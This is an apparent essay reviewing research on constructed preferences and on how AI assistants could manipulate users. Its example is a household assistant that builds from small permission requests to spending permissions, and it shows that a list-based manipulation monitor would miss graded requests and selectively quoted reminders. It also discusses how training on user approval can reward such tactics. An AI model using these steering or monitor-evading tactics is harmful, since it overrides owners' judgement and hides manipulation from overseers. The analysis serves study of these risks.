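| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | It holds over time and across wordings, predicts behaviour, and fits related views | Use it for training |

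They applied the categories to 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same response two clearly different ratings. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator, for instance, rated an AI system's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The 44 cases include only conflicting ratings, so they don't show how common each category is among answers in general. Telling the first two categories apart takes judgement, because it depends on whether the content gave the person anything to have a preference about.

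Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed preference can be treated as a weak one when people weigh real considerations differently at different times. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts leans towards A, and a statistical model can record that. The researchers object to this treatment when there is no preference at all, or when the answers follow the wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn.

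The taxonomy is less useful for answers given in sequence. It relies mainly on inconsistency to identify constructed preferences, but a person who fits each answer to the last one will be consistent. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, students priced longer noises higher and kept to their pattern over repeated trials, so their answers had the stability and coherent structure that Ghafouri and colleagues expect of genuine preferences. A researcher would have seen the problem only by comparing students who had started in different places.

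### Learning or being held to an answer

An owner's answers may become steadier because she is learning what she wants. In that case, experience, information or further thought gives her reasons for an answer that she could have reached without committing herself earlier. Her answers may also become steadier because she is held to what she said, and gives an answer mainly because she gave an earlier one. A designer therefore can't tell which is happening just by checking whether her answers are stable.

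In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 students get to know unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the payment that came with them. Some students only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and some chose between them. The choosers faced either easy choices, in which one option was plainly worse, or hard ones, in which the worse noise paid more. Preferences settled fastest among students who faced the hard choices, which suggests that they were learning about the trade-offs. But in two further studies, making a choice, and choosing repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. Choosing makes people think about what matters to them, and it also gives them a position to stay consistent with.

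#### A novice who discovers a taste

Suppose the owner has never used a scheduling assistant and can't say whether she wants her meetings grouped together or spread out. The assistant shows her a sample week of each. She notices that the grouped week leaves two mornings free and says she wants that one. She didn't have this preference before, and she would not have formed it without the assistant.

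This looks like learning, because she can give the free mornings as a reason. She would find that reason just as persuasive if she had never answered a question, and she can check it by living through a week of grouped meetings. If six meetings in a row exhaust her, she can change her mind, and a good assistant will let her do so without mentioning her earlier answers.

But the assistant also chose the examples. If both sample weeks contain 30 meetings, she may settle on grouping them without considering whether she wants so many. If the assistant starts with a cleaner who charges $60 an hour, one who charges $40 may seem cheap, and she may judge every other service by that standard. A single conversation can teach her something true about the options and also give her an arbitrary standard, so it makes little sense to label the whole profile as either learned or imposed.

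#### A user who would disown the result

Now suppose the owner has given the assistant three permissions in a row, the last of which lets it spend up to $500 without asking. A friend shows her the full record. It begins with her remark that she would never trust a machine with money. The assistant then makes a series of small requests, each time mentioning that she had already agreed to the one before. She says she never meant to end up there and withdraws the permission.

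Her reaction is evidence that the sequence, rather than her reasons, led her to agree. If she had changed her mind because the assistant had proved reliable, the record would have reminded her of that, and she could have said so.

The evidence isn't conclusive. People dislike discovering that someone has influenced them, even when the influence benefits them. The owner might withdraw a permission that suits her just to show that nobody pushes her around, or because her friend is watching. She could check for this by waiting a few weeks and then reconsidering the permission on its merits.

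If a user sees the whole record of her decisions and disowns the result, that is stronger evidence of pressure than her endorsement would be of learning. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants defended choices they had never made, and a user who wants to appear consistent has a similar motive to approve of her own past decisions.

#### Two orders and two profiles

The hardest case involves no obvious pressure. The same owner could go through either of two versions of an interview about the value of her free time. If the assistant begins with expensive services, it concludes that an hour is worth $28 to her, and if it begins with cheap ones, it concludes $17. In both versions, her answers are consistent with each other and stay the same for months, and after reading a full account of the questions, she says the result describes her.

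Even if one profile must be wrong, nothing about the owner shows which. She learned no fact in one interview that she missed in the other, and nobody reminded her of earlier answers or made it awkward to change them. If she began with only a rough range, the first question narrowed it, and did so differently in each interview. The distinction between learning and pressure does not cover this case, because it assumes she already had a preference to learn about or depart from.

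If we treat both profiles as equally correct, whoever chooses the order of the questions decides what the owner's time is worth and can point to her sincere agreement as proof. It seems more accurate to say that she values an hour at between $17 and $28 and has no exact figure. The assistant can act with confidence where the two profiles agree. She would pay $12 for each hour a service saves her, and she would refuse to pay $35. At $22, the assistant doesn't know whether she would pay, however precise its records look, so it should ask her about that service.

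In practice, the owner goes through only one interview, so the assistant sees only one of the two profiles. A method that rules out possibilities after each answer will narrow the range and then stop, with high confidence in a number that depends on its starting point. The designer can learn how much results tend to vary with question order only by comparing users who were randomly assigned different orders.

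### Helping people construct preferences

Saracay and colleagues argue that AI systems should help people construct preferences instead of only asking for them. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects where she can safely walk. She can't answer if the system asks what depth she wants, but she may buy the wrong boots if it never raises the subject. Saracay and colleagues propose that systems ask directly about features people already understand, show examples of features people need to see before they can judge them, and explain features that require technical knowledge.

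In one study, AI agents helped simulated shoppers who were initially unaware of many features and learned of them only when the agent raised them in the right way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item in 94.3% of cases when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, but in 27.6% after five turns of conversation with shoppers who had to develop theirs. None of the five models tested exceeded 56%. The agents could usually find items, but they taught the shoppers too little to recognize the right one.

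In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the social media feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they had not considered. The others revised their descriptions alone with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% were neutral. People who had revised alone were almost evenly split. Those interviewed also wanted to see more of the individual posts in the new feed, and the benefit was greatest for people whose first descriptions had left out their more specific preferences.

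These results favour the view that the interview helps people express preferences they already have, since people judged actual posts rather than a flattering summary of themselves. But a person who has just told an interviewer that she dislikes sarcasm may rate sarcastic posts lower to stay consistent with her answer. Randomly assigning people to different interviews, and asking them to judge posts again some weeks later, would help to separate existing preferences from those the interview created.

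The opposing concern is that a duty to help people construct preferences gives systems a licence to steer them. If the owner has no settled view to contradict, the assistant can guide her towards almost any profile and call the result help. Slovic discusses a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about doctors. Under informed consent, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides according to her own values. But if the patient forms those values partly while the doctor explains the options, the doctor can't claim only to have informed her. MacLean concluded that doctors should help construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rules for doing so.

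Saracay and colleagues' benchmark cannot settle this disagreement, because each simulated shopper has a target item from the start. The agent can affect whether the shopper finds that item, but not what the shopper wants. This design suits the boots much better than the value of an hour. Boots that slip on wet rock are a bad choice whatever the buyer came to believe in the shop, but no later event will show that $28 was right and $17 wrong.

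Even constructed preferences limit how far people can be steered, though. The students who named very different prices for a keyboard still ranked it above the trackball, and neither the first number nor the order of the noises changed how annoying students found the noise compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. An assistant that talks its owner into a service she would rank last has gone against a preference she already had. But her preferences don't protect her from being steered among the answers she finds acceptable.

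An elicitor has to start with some question, so it cannot avoid all influence within that range. It can vary its starting points, show cheap and expensive options together, and tell her when her answers leave a matter open. If its maker earns a commission on purchases and it starts with the $60 cleaner because that gets owners to spend more, it is steering her, even if every fact it gives her is true and she is happy with the final profile.

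## Deliberate use of sequential requests by an AI system

Suppose the firm that makes the household assistant earns a commission on everything the assistant buys. The firm then has a reason to want the owner to let the assistant spend money. The firm also decides which permissions exist, what the assistant should try to achieve, and what happens if the owner doesn't answer a request. Within those limits, the assistant chooses the wording and timing of each request.

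In *Unlocking the Potential of Conversational AI as a Sales Agent*, Siddique and Kwon suggest that AI sales agents could use foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face sequences to get customers to comply. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't test whether the idea works.

### What the elicitor controls

The order of the requests can influence the owner in two ways. An early yes about her calendar may make a later yes about money more likely, through any of the processes behind the foot-in-the-door effect, and she may judge later prices against the first one she sees. But a cautious designer would also put low-risk permissions first, so an outsider can't tell from the order alone whether the designer meant to influence her or to limit risk.

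A large jump between requests may undo the foot-in-the-door effect, as it seemed to in the low-balling experiments, while a very small first request may involve people too little to make much difference. Most experiments on growing requests used only two requests. An AI assistant could make twenty over a year, each barely larger than the last, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up or wear off over that many requests.

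Reminders use self-consistency pressure, which depends on the owner remembering what she said. A human salesperson may forget a remark from March, but the assistant has a complete record and can quote the parts that favour agreeing to its request.

Kraut's experiment with donors suggests that a label such as "you value convenience" may change how the owner sees herself. A preference profile consists largely of such labels. If the owner can read her profile, she can correct mistakes, but she also reads the firm's description of what sort of person she is. The firm could describe the same record of accepted offers as "you value convenience" or "you rarely compare prices", and only the first is likely to help sales.

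An assistant loses nothing by waiting between requests, so it can easily avoid the resistance that Chartrand and colleagues saw when the same person made a second request immediately. It could also ask a user for permission to buy train tickets on the day it has saved her from missing a train. She then has fresh evidence that the assistant is useful, which is a good reason to agree, but she may also feel grateful, which is a weaker reason.

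A default doesn't require her to say yes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of organ donation forms. Far more people register when the form assumes consent unless they object, partly because changing a default takes effort. Similarly, the assistant could announce that it will handle purchases under $20 unless she tells it not to. If self-perception theory is right, her silence should do little to change how she sees herself, because she hasn't done anything. But if the assistant later says, "You've been happy with small purchases since March," it misrepresents the default as a choice she made.

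### Where manipulation begins

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems. Carroll and colleagues describe four features on which the various definitions draw:

- An incentive exists if influencing people raises the reward that a system receives in training. The assistant has one if its training rewards accepted proposals.
- Intent means that the system's behaviour is best explained as planning towards an objective. This makes no claim about what goes on in a mind. If the assistant stopped using reminders once they no longer raised acceptance, that would be a sign of intent.
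- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm, on one proposal that they discuss, means that she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

On one account, manipulation differs from persuasion in being covert. If the owner knows that the assistant is trying to influence her, the influence counts as persuasion when she meaningfully assents to it and as coercion when she does not. The term "coercion" fits the household case poorly, because an owner who sees what the assistant is doing and resents it can still refuse, so the assistant has only pestered her.

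*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. A manipulator deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

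They then distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the disrespect to someone's ability to decide for herself, and on their definition every attempt at manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does and the change is bad for her. Suppose the assistant pressures the owner to let it spend money. If she refuses, or if she agrees and the arrangement happens to suit her, there is only process harm. If she agrees and the assistant buys things she would not have wanted, she suffers both.

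This distinction is useful when preferences are constructed. If an owner has no settled view of what her time is worth, it may be impossible to say whether a higher figure harms her, but one can still ask whether the assistant chose its questions to bypass her judgement.

### Truthfully repeating what someone said

A reminder is a hard case because it can be accurate and still put pressure on someone. Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can manipulate, as when someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane tells you about recent crashes. Suppose the owner let the assistant move her appointments in March, and said at the time that she would never trust a machine with money. Here are three things it might say in June:

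1. "In March you let me move appointments but said you didn't want me handling money. Has that changed?"
2. "You already let me move your appointments, so may I pay the cancellation fees too?"
3. "You already let me move your appointments, so may I pay the cancellation fees too? I mention it because people say yes more often after a reminder."

The first is an honest reminder because it includes the part of her earlier answer that counts against the request and leaves her free to revise that answer. She may have forgotten what she said, and being reminded helps her decide.

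Every fact in the second is also true. But "so" presents the earlier permission as a reason for the new one, although her willingness to have appointments moved is little evidence that she would pay fees. The assistant also leaves out her remark about money, which is the most relevant thing she said. On Akbulut and colleagues' definition, the request is manipulation if the assistant or its maker chose the wording to exploit her wish to be consistent. It is clumsy but innocent if the assistant merely retrieved the most recent permission.

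Covertness is harder to judge. The owner can see the reminder and knows that the assistant wants an answer, but she probably doesn't know that it selected this part of the record for its effect on her. Whether that makes the influence covert depends on how much a person must be unaware of, and Carroll and colleagues say that this question has no general answer.

The two approaches can classify the third version differently. Because the owner now knows what the reminder is for, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if she goes along with it willingly. But knowing about a pressure does not necessarily remove it, and the reminder still gives her no good reason to pay the fees automatically. Akbulut and colleagues could therefore still count it as manipulation, even though its goal is transparent and they treat transparency about goals as one mark of rational persuasion.

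A true reminder can still be manipulative, so the assistant's behavior across many conversations is better evidence of manipulation than whether a reminder is true. If the assistant brings up earlier refusals as readily as earlier permissions, it is probably giving people information. That explanation is less plausible if it mentions only the permissions, and only when it is requesting something.

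European law requires more than process harm. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, provided that they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. An assistant that persuades its owner to spend a few unnecessary dollars a month would probably fall outside the prohibition. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, but a rule that requires significant harm may be slow to cover such cases.

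### Two questions and less checking

Asking people questions can make them more accepting, even when none of the questions is a request for permission. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each task had firm requirements, for example that the lock had to be installed within a week. Half of the participants received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and then received a recommendation that followed their answers.

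Each participant saw three recommendations, and two of them broke one of the requirements. For instance, a recommended lock might suit someone who wanted to install it herself but take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements beside it.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
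| Accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, recommendations with a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 13. Participants who had answered questions were more willing to accept recommendations in general, but not clearly worse at telling good advice from bad, since both groups accepted correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones by about the same margin. Those who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant.

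Consistency is not the most natural explanation for this result, even though a small request came first and acceptance rose, as in a foot-in-the-door effect. Saying that you would like to install a lock yourself doesn't commit you to accepting one that arrives too late. A participant could consistently have rejected the late lock and asked for another to install herself.

Zheng and colleagues think that people felt understood and therefore treated the matter as settled. In support of this, the extra acceptance of mistakes came mostly from topics that the conversation had covered. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 43% when it concerned a part that the assistant had not asked about, close to the 39% in the group that received no questions.

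The recommendations also suited these participants better. In the group without questions, a computer picked the preferences at random, so many people received something they wouldn't have chosen. That group asked for changes on grounds of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that answered questions. Some of the difference in acceptance is therefore a sensible response to better advice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the personalized answer. They also did not measure self-consistency pressure, which may have played some part, since asking for changes to a paragraph that follows your own choice might feel like taking the choice back.

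The household assistant's series of questions could therefore raise acceptance even if the owner feels no pressure to be consistent. After it asks her which days suit her and whether she minds perfumed products, she may approve a cleaner without noticing that the contract runs for a year. Telling her she can change her mind would help little, because she doesn't know there is anything to reconsider. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have actually checked, or ask people to compare a proposal with their requirements before accepting it.

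### What people did after talking to a model with a goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when a language model does try to change people's minds. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policy, investing and health supplements. Each study had three randomly assigned groups:

- People in the control group read one-sided information cards and did not talk to the model.
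- People in the second group talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent information.
- People in the third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and for one that involved giving up or risking part of their participation bonus. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

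| Commitment | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Policy: donate some of the bonus | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Investing: consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Investing: put bonus money into the chosen strategy | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health: consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
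| Health: give up some of the bonus to try the supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only two of the six commitments, signing the petition and investing the bonus, differed significantly between the control group and the groups that talked to the model. The largest gap was about 10 percentage points. Donations differed in the same direction as petition signing, but chance could explain that difference.

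The higher rates may not reflect manipulation. The control group read cards, so some of the difference may come from being able to ask questions and get answers. Investing the bonus also wasn't obviously a mistake, since participants were told the money could double, stay the same or shrink. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

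Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one such tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the six commitments. The model with explicit instructions did change beliefs more in some cases, especially about health supplements.

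Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and guilt may look ineffective because the model used it when someone was already resisting. Another language model identified the tactics. It did well on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Such errors would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker.

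These results suggest that a firm needn't specify any tactics, since giving the model a goal was enough to change some of what people did. The list of tactics is a problem for anyone trying to monitor such a system, because its eight entries include false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform, but not graded requests or selective reminders. An assistant could use only true statements to lead its owner from granting calendar access to granting a spending permission, and monitoring based on this list would record no manipulation.

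The policy studies contained a small sequence of requests, because every participant received both the petition and the request for money. Signing could have made people more willing to donate. But nobody received the donation request alone, so the data can't show whether it did.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) reports much stronger effects from appeals to authority, urgency, popularity and altruism. The 120 participants scored 0.58 on an index of vulnerability after appeals to authority, compared with 0.22 after neutral responses. But the index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, so the difference doesn't show how many more people complied. This study did not test graded requests either.

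### Advice that left donations unchanged

A conversation with a language model doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

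Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants still rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

The reported statistics imply that the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect on giving, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a sizeable decrease remains possible.

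It also doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because this model wasn't given a goal. Its instructions told it to stay on the topic of the donation but not to argue for any amount. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested £36.70 on average. A firm that wanted larger donations would presumably have given it different instructions.

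In Maier and colleagues' study, participants who received advice began by stating a non-binding figure for how much they planned to give, while those without advice went straight to their final decision. The first figure strongly predicted the final one. People may have already known what they wanted to give, or self-consistency pressure may have made them reluctant to change a figure they had stated, which would also have weakened the influence of the advice. The results can't separate these explanations because only the advice groups stated a first figure. If stating a position does make people reluctant to change it, an AI assistant's early question could help them resist its persuasion as well as make them easier to persuade.

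### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model building up to a request in steps with the same model making that request directly. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments with a customer-service chatbot and a robot.

Studies of persuasion in conversation are relevant but don't fill this gap. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) identified foot-in-the-door as one of the strategies people used in conversations where they asked someone to donate to charity. According to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), that analysis covered 252 conversations and found that only one strategy, providing information about how to donate, was significantly associated with donating. This is weak evidence against foot-in-the-door, because the persuaders chose their own strategies and may have suggested a small amount mainly to people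 who seemed reluctant.

*Foot-in-the-door* can also mean something looser in this work. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent asks, "Why not start with $1?" The other party says money is tight, and the agent then uses an emotional appeal to ask for the same dollar. The other party hasn't agreed to anything and the agent doesn't ask for more, so the exchange doesn't test whether agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to another.

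Simulated participants can't replace real ones here. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reran Freedman and Fraser's first experiment with language models playing the housewives. Language models were probably trained on many descriptions of that experiment, so they could reproduce its results without showing how anyone would respond to an AI assistant today.

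A company with many users could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by randomly assigning new owners of a household assistant to a series of growing requests, a direct-request control or an information-only control. Deciding how much freedom to give the model would be harder. Fixing its wording would prevent it from adapting, which might be what makes a language model more effective than a script. But if the model can adapt, making more requests also gives it more opportunities to persuade, so the information-only control would need equally long conversations.

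Companies may already have some of the necessary data, since they routinely test different versions of their products. But they have little reason to publish evidence that their own systems manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues describe the same obstacle in research on recommendation systems, where outsiders rarely get the access they need to check for manipulation.

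## How optimization could produce the same pattern unintended

An assistant could come to use small requests to win larger ones even if nobody at the firm has heard of the foot-in-the-door effect. Developers improve AI systems by trying variations and keeping those that score well. If a series of growing requests scores better than a single direct request, this process can favour the series without anyone intending it.

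### The argument and its objections

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers score the system on approval, on completed requests, or on how well it predicts people's later answers.
2. The order of requests changes people's answers.
3. Training tries out different orders.
4. When a later answer raises the score, some of the credit reaches the earlier questions that helped to bring it about.
5. Training therefore favours sequences that raise agreement.

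*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models on user approval, using the hearts that people attach to its chatbot's replies. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the language models to score well on it. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. Pushing too hard on this score also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

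Rewarding other qualities alongside approval may not prevent this pattern. Han and colleagues, for example, also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and gave hearts less than a quarter of the total weight. But a polite request to read someone's calendar is neither unhelpful nor dangerous, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time would probably pass every step of the sequence.

Whether the order of requests changes the answers is less certain. The average effect between people is small and sometimes reverses, and nobody seems to have measured it for a language model that asks for permissions. However, training keeps the sequences that worked, so an effect on some requests or some users would be enough to produce the pattern.

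Random variation may be enough for training to find the right sequence of requests, even if a helpful model mostly asks for what it needs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a model that behaved almost entirely properly, and random variation in its replies let training find harmful tactics within a few rounds. If a firm fixes the order of permission requests in its code, however, training can't find a better one.

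Training with simulated users can find only the order effects that those users show. These may differ from the order effects in people, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the door-in-the-face effect appears in some language models and reverses in others.

The hardest step is crediting an early question for a later yes. Much of the training that developers do today scores one reply at a time, so a yes in June does nothing to reinforce a question from March. But some methods score whole conversations, and a firm that compares complete versions of its product credits everything in the winning version, including its opening questions. When each request earns its own reward, a small request can be reinforced without any credit for what follows.

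Even if all of this holds, users may see where the requests are leading and refuse the early ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can steer an engagement-maximizing algorithm by turning down tempting items. Those who look far enough ahead succeed, and the algorithm steers the others towards its own objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. A button for "don't ask me about money" might do the same for the household assistant. But the model assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so it leaves out people whose preferences the questions have changed.

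### When the small request pays

Suppose that 30% of owners let the assistant spend money if it asks them directly. If it first asks to read their calendars, 90% agree. Of those who agreed, 42% then accept the spending request, and so do 5% of those who refused. Overall acceptance is

0.90 × 42% + 0.10 × 5% = 37.8% + 0.5% = 38.3%

The sequence therefore adds 8.3 percentage points. Comparing 42% with 30% would overstate the effect because the 42% excludes owners who refused the small request.

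The next table shows how the two approaches score under different objectives. The last three rows favour asking directly.

| What the developer rewards | Direct request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the spending request | 0.30 | 0.383 |
| Every yes, added up | 0.30 | 0.90 + 0.383 = 1.283 |
| Share of all requests accepted | 30% | 1.283 / 2 = 64% |
| Approval of the first request only | 30% | 90% |
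| Acceptance of the spending request, minus 0.1 per request made | 0.20 | 0.183 |
| Spending permissions kept, minus those later withdrawn | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.083 = 0.217 |
| Correct prediction of the answer about spending | 70% | 61.7% |

The row on withdrawals assumes the most favourable case for this objective, in which the additional 8.3% of owners all change their minds and nobody else does. If owners never look at their settings again, they won't withdraw anything, and the sequence would score higher.

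Rewarding only immediate approval doesn't remove the pattern. The assistant still starts with the calendar request, which has a 90% chance of approval as a first request, compared with 30% for the spending request. If another easy request is available, the assistant will make that next, leaving the spending request until nothing easier remains. The requests therefore grow, even though the earlier ones get no credit for later answers. This would happen even if order had no effect on the owner. If order does have an effect, the assistant's records will include that effect.

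### Rewarding accurate predictions

An assistant rewarded for predicting what its owner will say can improve its score by making the owner more predictable. A firm might choose this reward over one for agreement because it seems safer, since a good prediction is normally a sign that the system understands the person. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service that developers score on predicting clicks. The service can raise its score by predicting better, by changing its users' interests, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls a change that an algorithm causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift".

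In the household example, predicting that every owner will refuse the direct request is right 70% of the time. After the calendar request, more owners accept, so predicting refusal for everyone is still the best guess but is right only 61.7% of the time. A modest foot-in-the-door effect therefore makes the answer about spending harder to predict.

A stronger effect reverses this. Suppose the assistant reminds owners that they have already granted calendar access, and 75% of that group then accepts. Predicting a yes for them and a no for the others is right 77% of the time:

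0.90 × 75% + 0.10 × 95% = 77%

With these figures, the sequence scores higher than a direct request once about 67% of the first group accepts. But a reminder that annoyed people into refusing would also score well. If only 10% of the first group accepted, predicting that everyone would refuse would be right 90.5% of the time. Scoring predictions rewards anything that makes people's answers more predictable, which self-consistency pressure can do.

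The score also depends on which answers it includes. Averaged over both questions, accuracy in the original sequence is about 76%, higher than the 70% for a direct request, because answers to the calendar question are easy to predict. A developer could read the higher figure as evidence that the assistant has come to know its owners.

### Reinforcement learning, question selection and product tests

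Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making behaviour that led to a high score more likely. The discount factor, usually written γ, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, so it determines how much credit earlier steps receive. Suppose the developer rewards only acceptance of the spending request. Asking directly is then worth 0.30 and asking about the calendar first is worth γ × 0.383, so the sequence is worth more if γ is above about 0.78. If γ is zero, the calendar request receives no credit and training drops it.

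Adaptive question selection doesn't change the model. If it picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, as one version of CAPE does, it tends to ask about money first. A question with a 90% chance of a yes yields about 0.47 bits of information, while one with a 30% chance yields about 0.88. As long as answers depend only on people's preferences, this method gives no advantage to starting with an easy yes.

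The danger returns if developers reward a system for becoming certain about a person, whether or not it is right. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students with different learning styles. A separate model guessed each student's style after every turn. The teacher received a bonus that depended in some versions on the probability given to the student's true style, and in others on how confident the guess was.

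Bonuses for accuracy made the teaching more personal. Another language model preferred one of the models trained this way to a model trained without a bonus in 75% of comparisons. With a bonus for confidence, the teacher did well with students who liked hands-on activities and badly with those who liked stories. In one conversation, it kept insisting on hands-on work even though the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it mainly to the other part of the reward, which ignored the individual student's preferences.

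Tying the bonus to the true style worked because Wan and colleagues had assigned the styles themselves. Developers can't look up a real user's true preferences, so they might check the system's guesses against the user's later answers, which the system can influence. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a coaching system that gets a small bonus, early in each conversation, for becoming more certain about the user's type, a combination of health literacy and confidence in one's own abilities. The system can earn this bonus even if it has identified the wrong type, though the bonus only supplements the main scores.

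Product A/B testing shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the one that does better. If one version of the household assistant starts with the calendar and the other starts with money, the firm can count spending permissions after a month and keep the calendar version because it got more, without checking whether the earlier question led to the later yes. With acceptance at 38.3% for the calendar version and 30% for the money version, the firm would need about 510 owners per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A designer may have proposed the calendar version only because it seemed a gentler introduction.

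Krueger and colleagues showed how selection of this kind can undo a precaution in training. In their game, a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point immediately but gains a full point on the next turn, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The learners received credit only for the current turn, so they should have defected, and most ordinary ones did.

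The researchers then ran many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, although no individual learner received credit for future points. A helpful opening question resembles cooperation because it uses a turn and brings its benefit later. Even without this selection, one standard learning method that was also set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its previous and current moves tended to be the same.

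In a simulated news service, adding this selection step made predictions more accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The difference appeared only among learners that already predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, it gives no evidence of how easily real readers' interests change.

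They also tested a remedy they call context swapping, in which learners rotate between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This largely prevented the problem in the simple games but did not work well in the news simulation. With the household assistant, the version that asks for calendar access would rarely be the one that later asks about money, but every version would still earn approval for its own easy question.

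### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what to aim for while acting on what it has learned so far. A reward function assigns a score to everything that might happen. In the paper's framework, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, based on the full history h of the agent's actions and observations.

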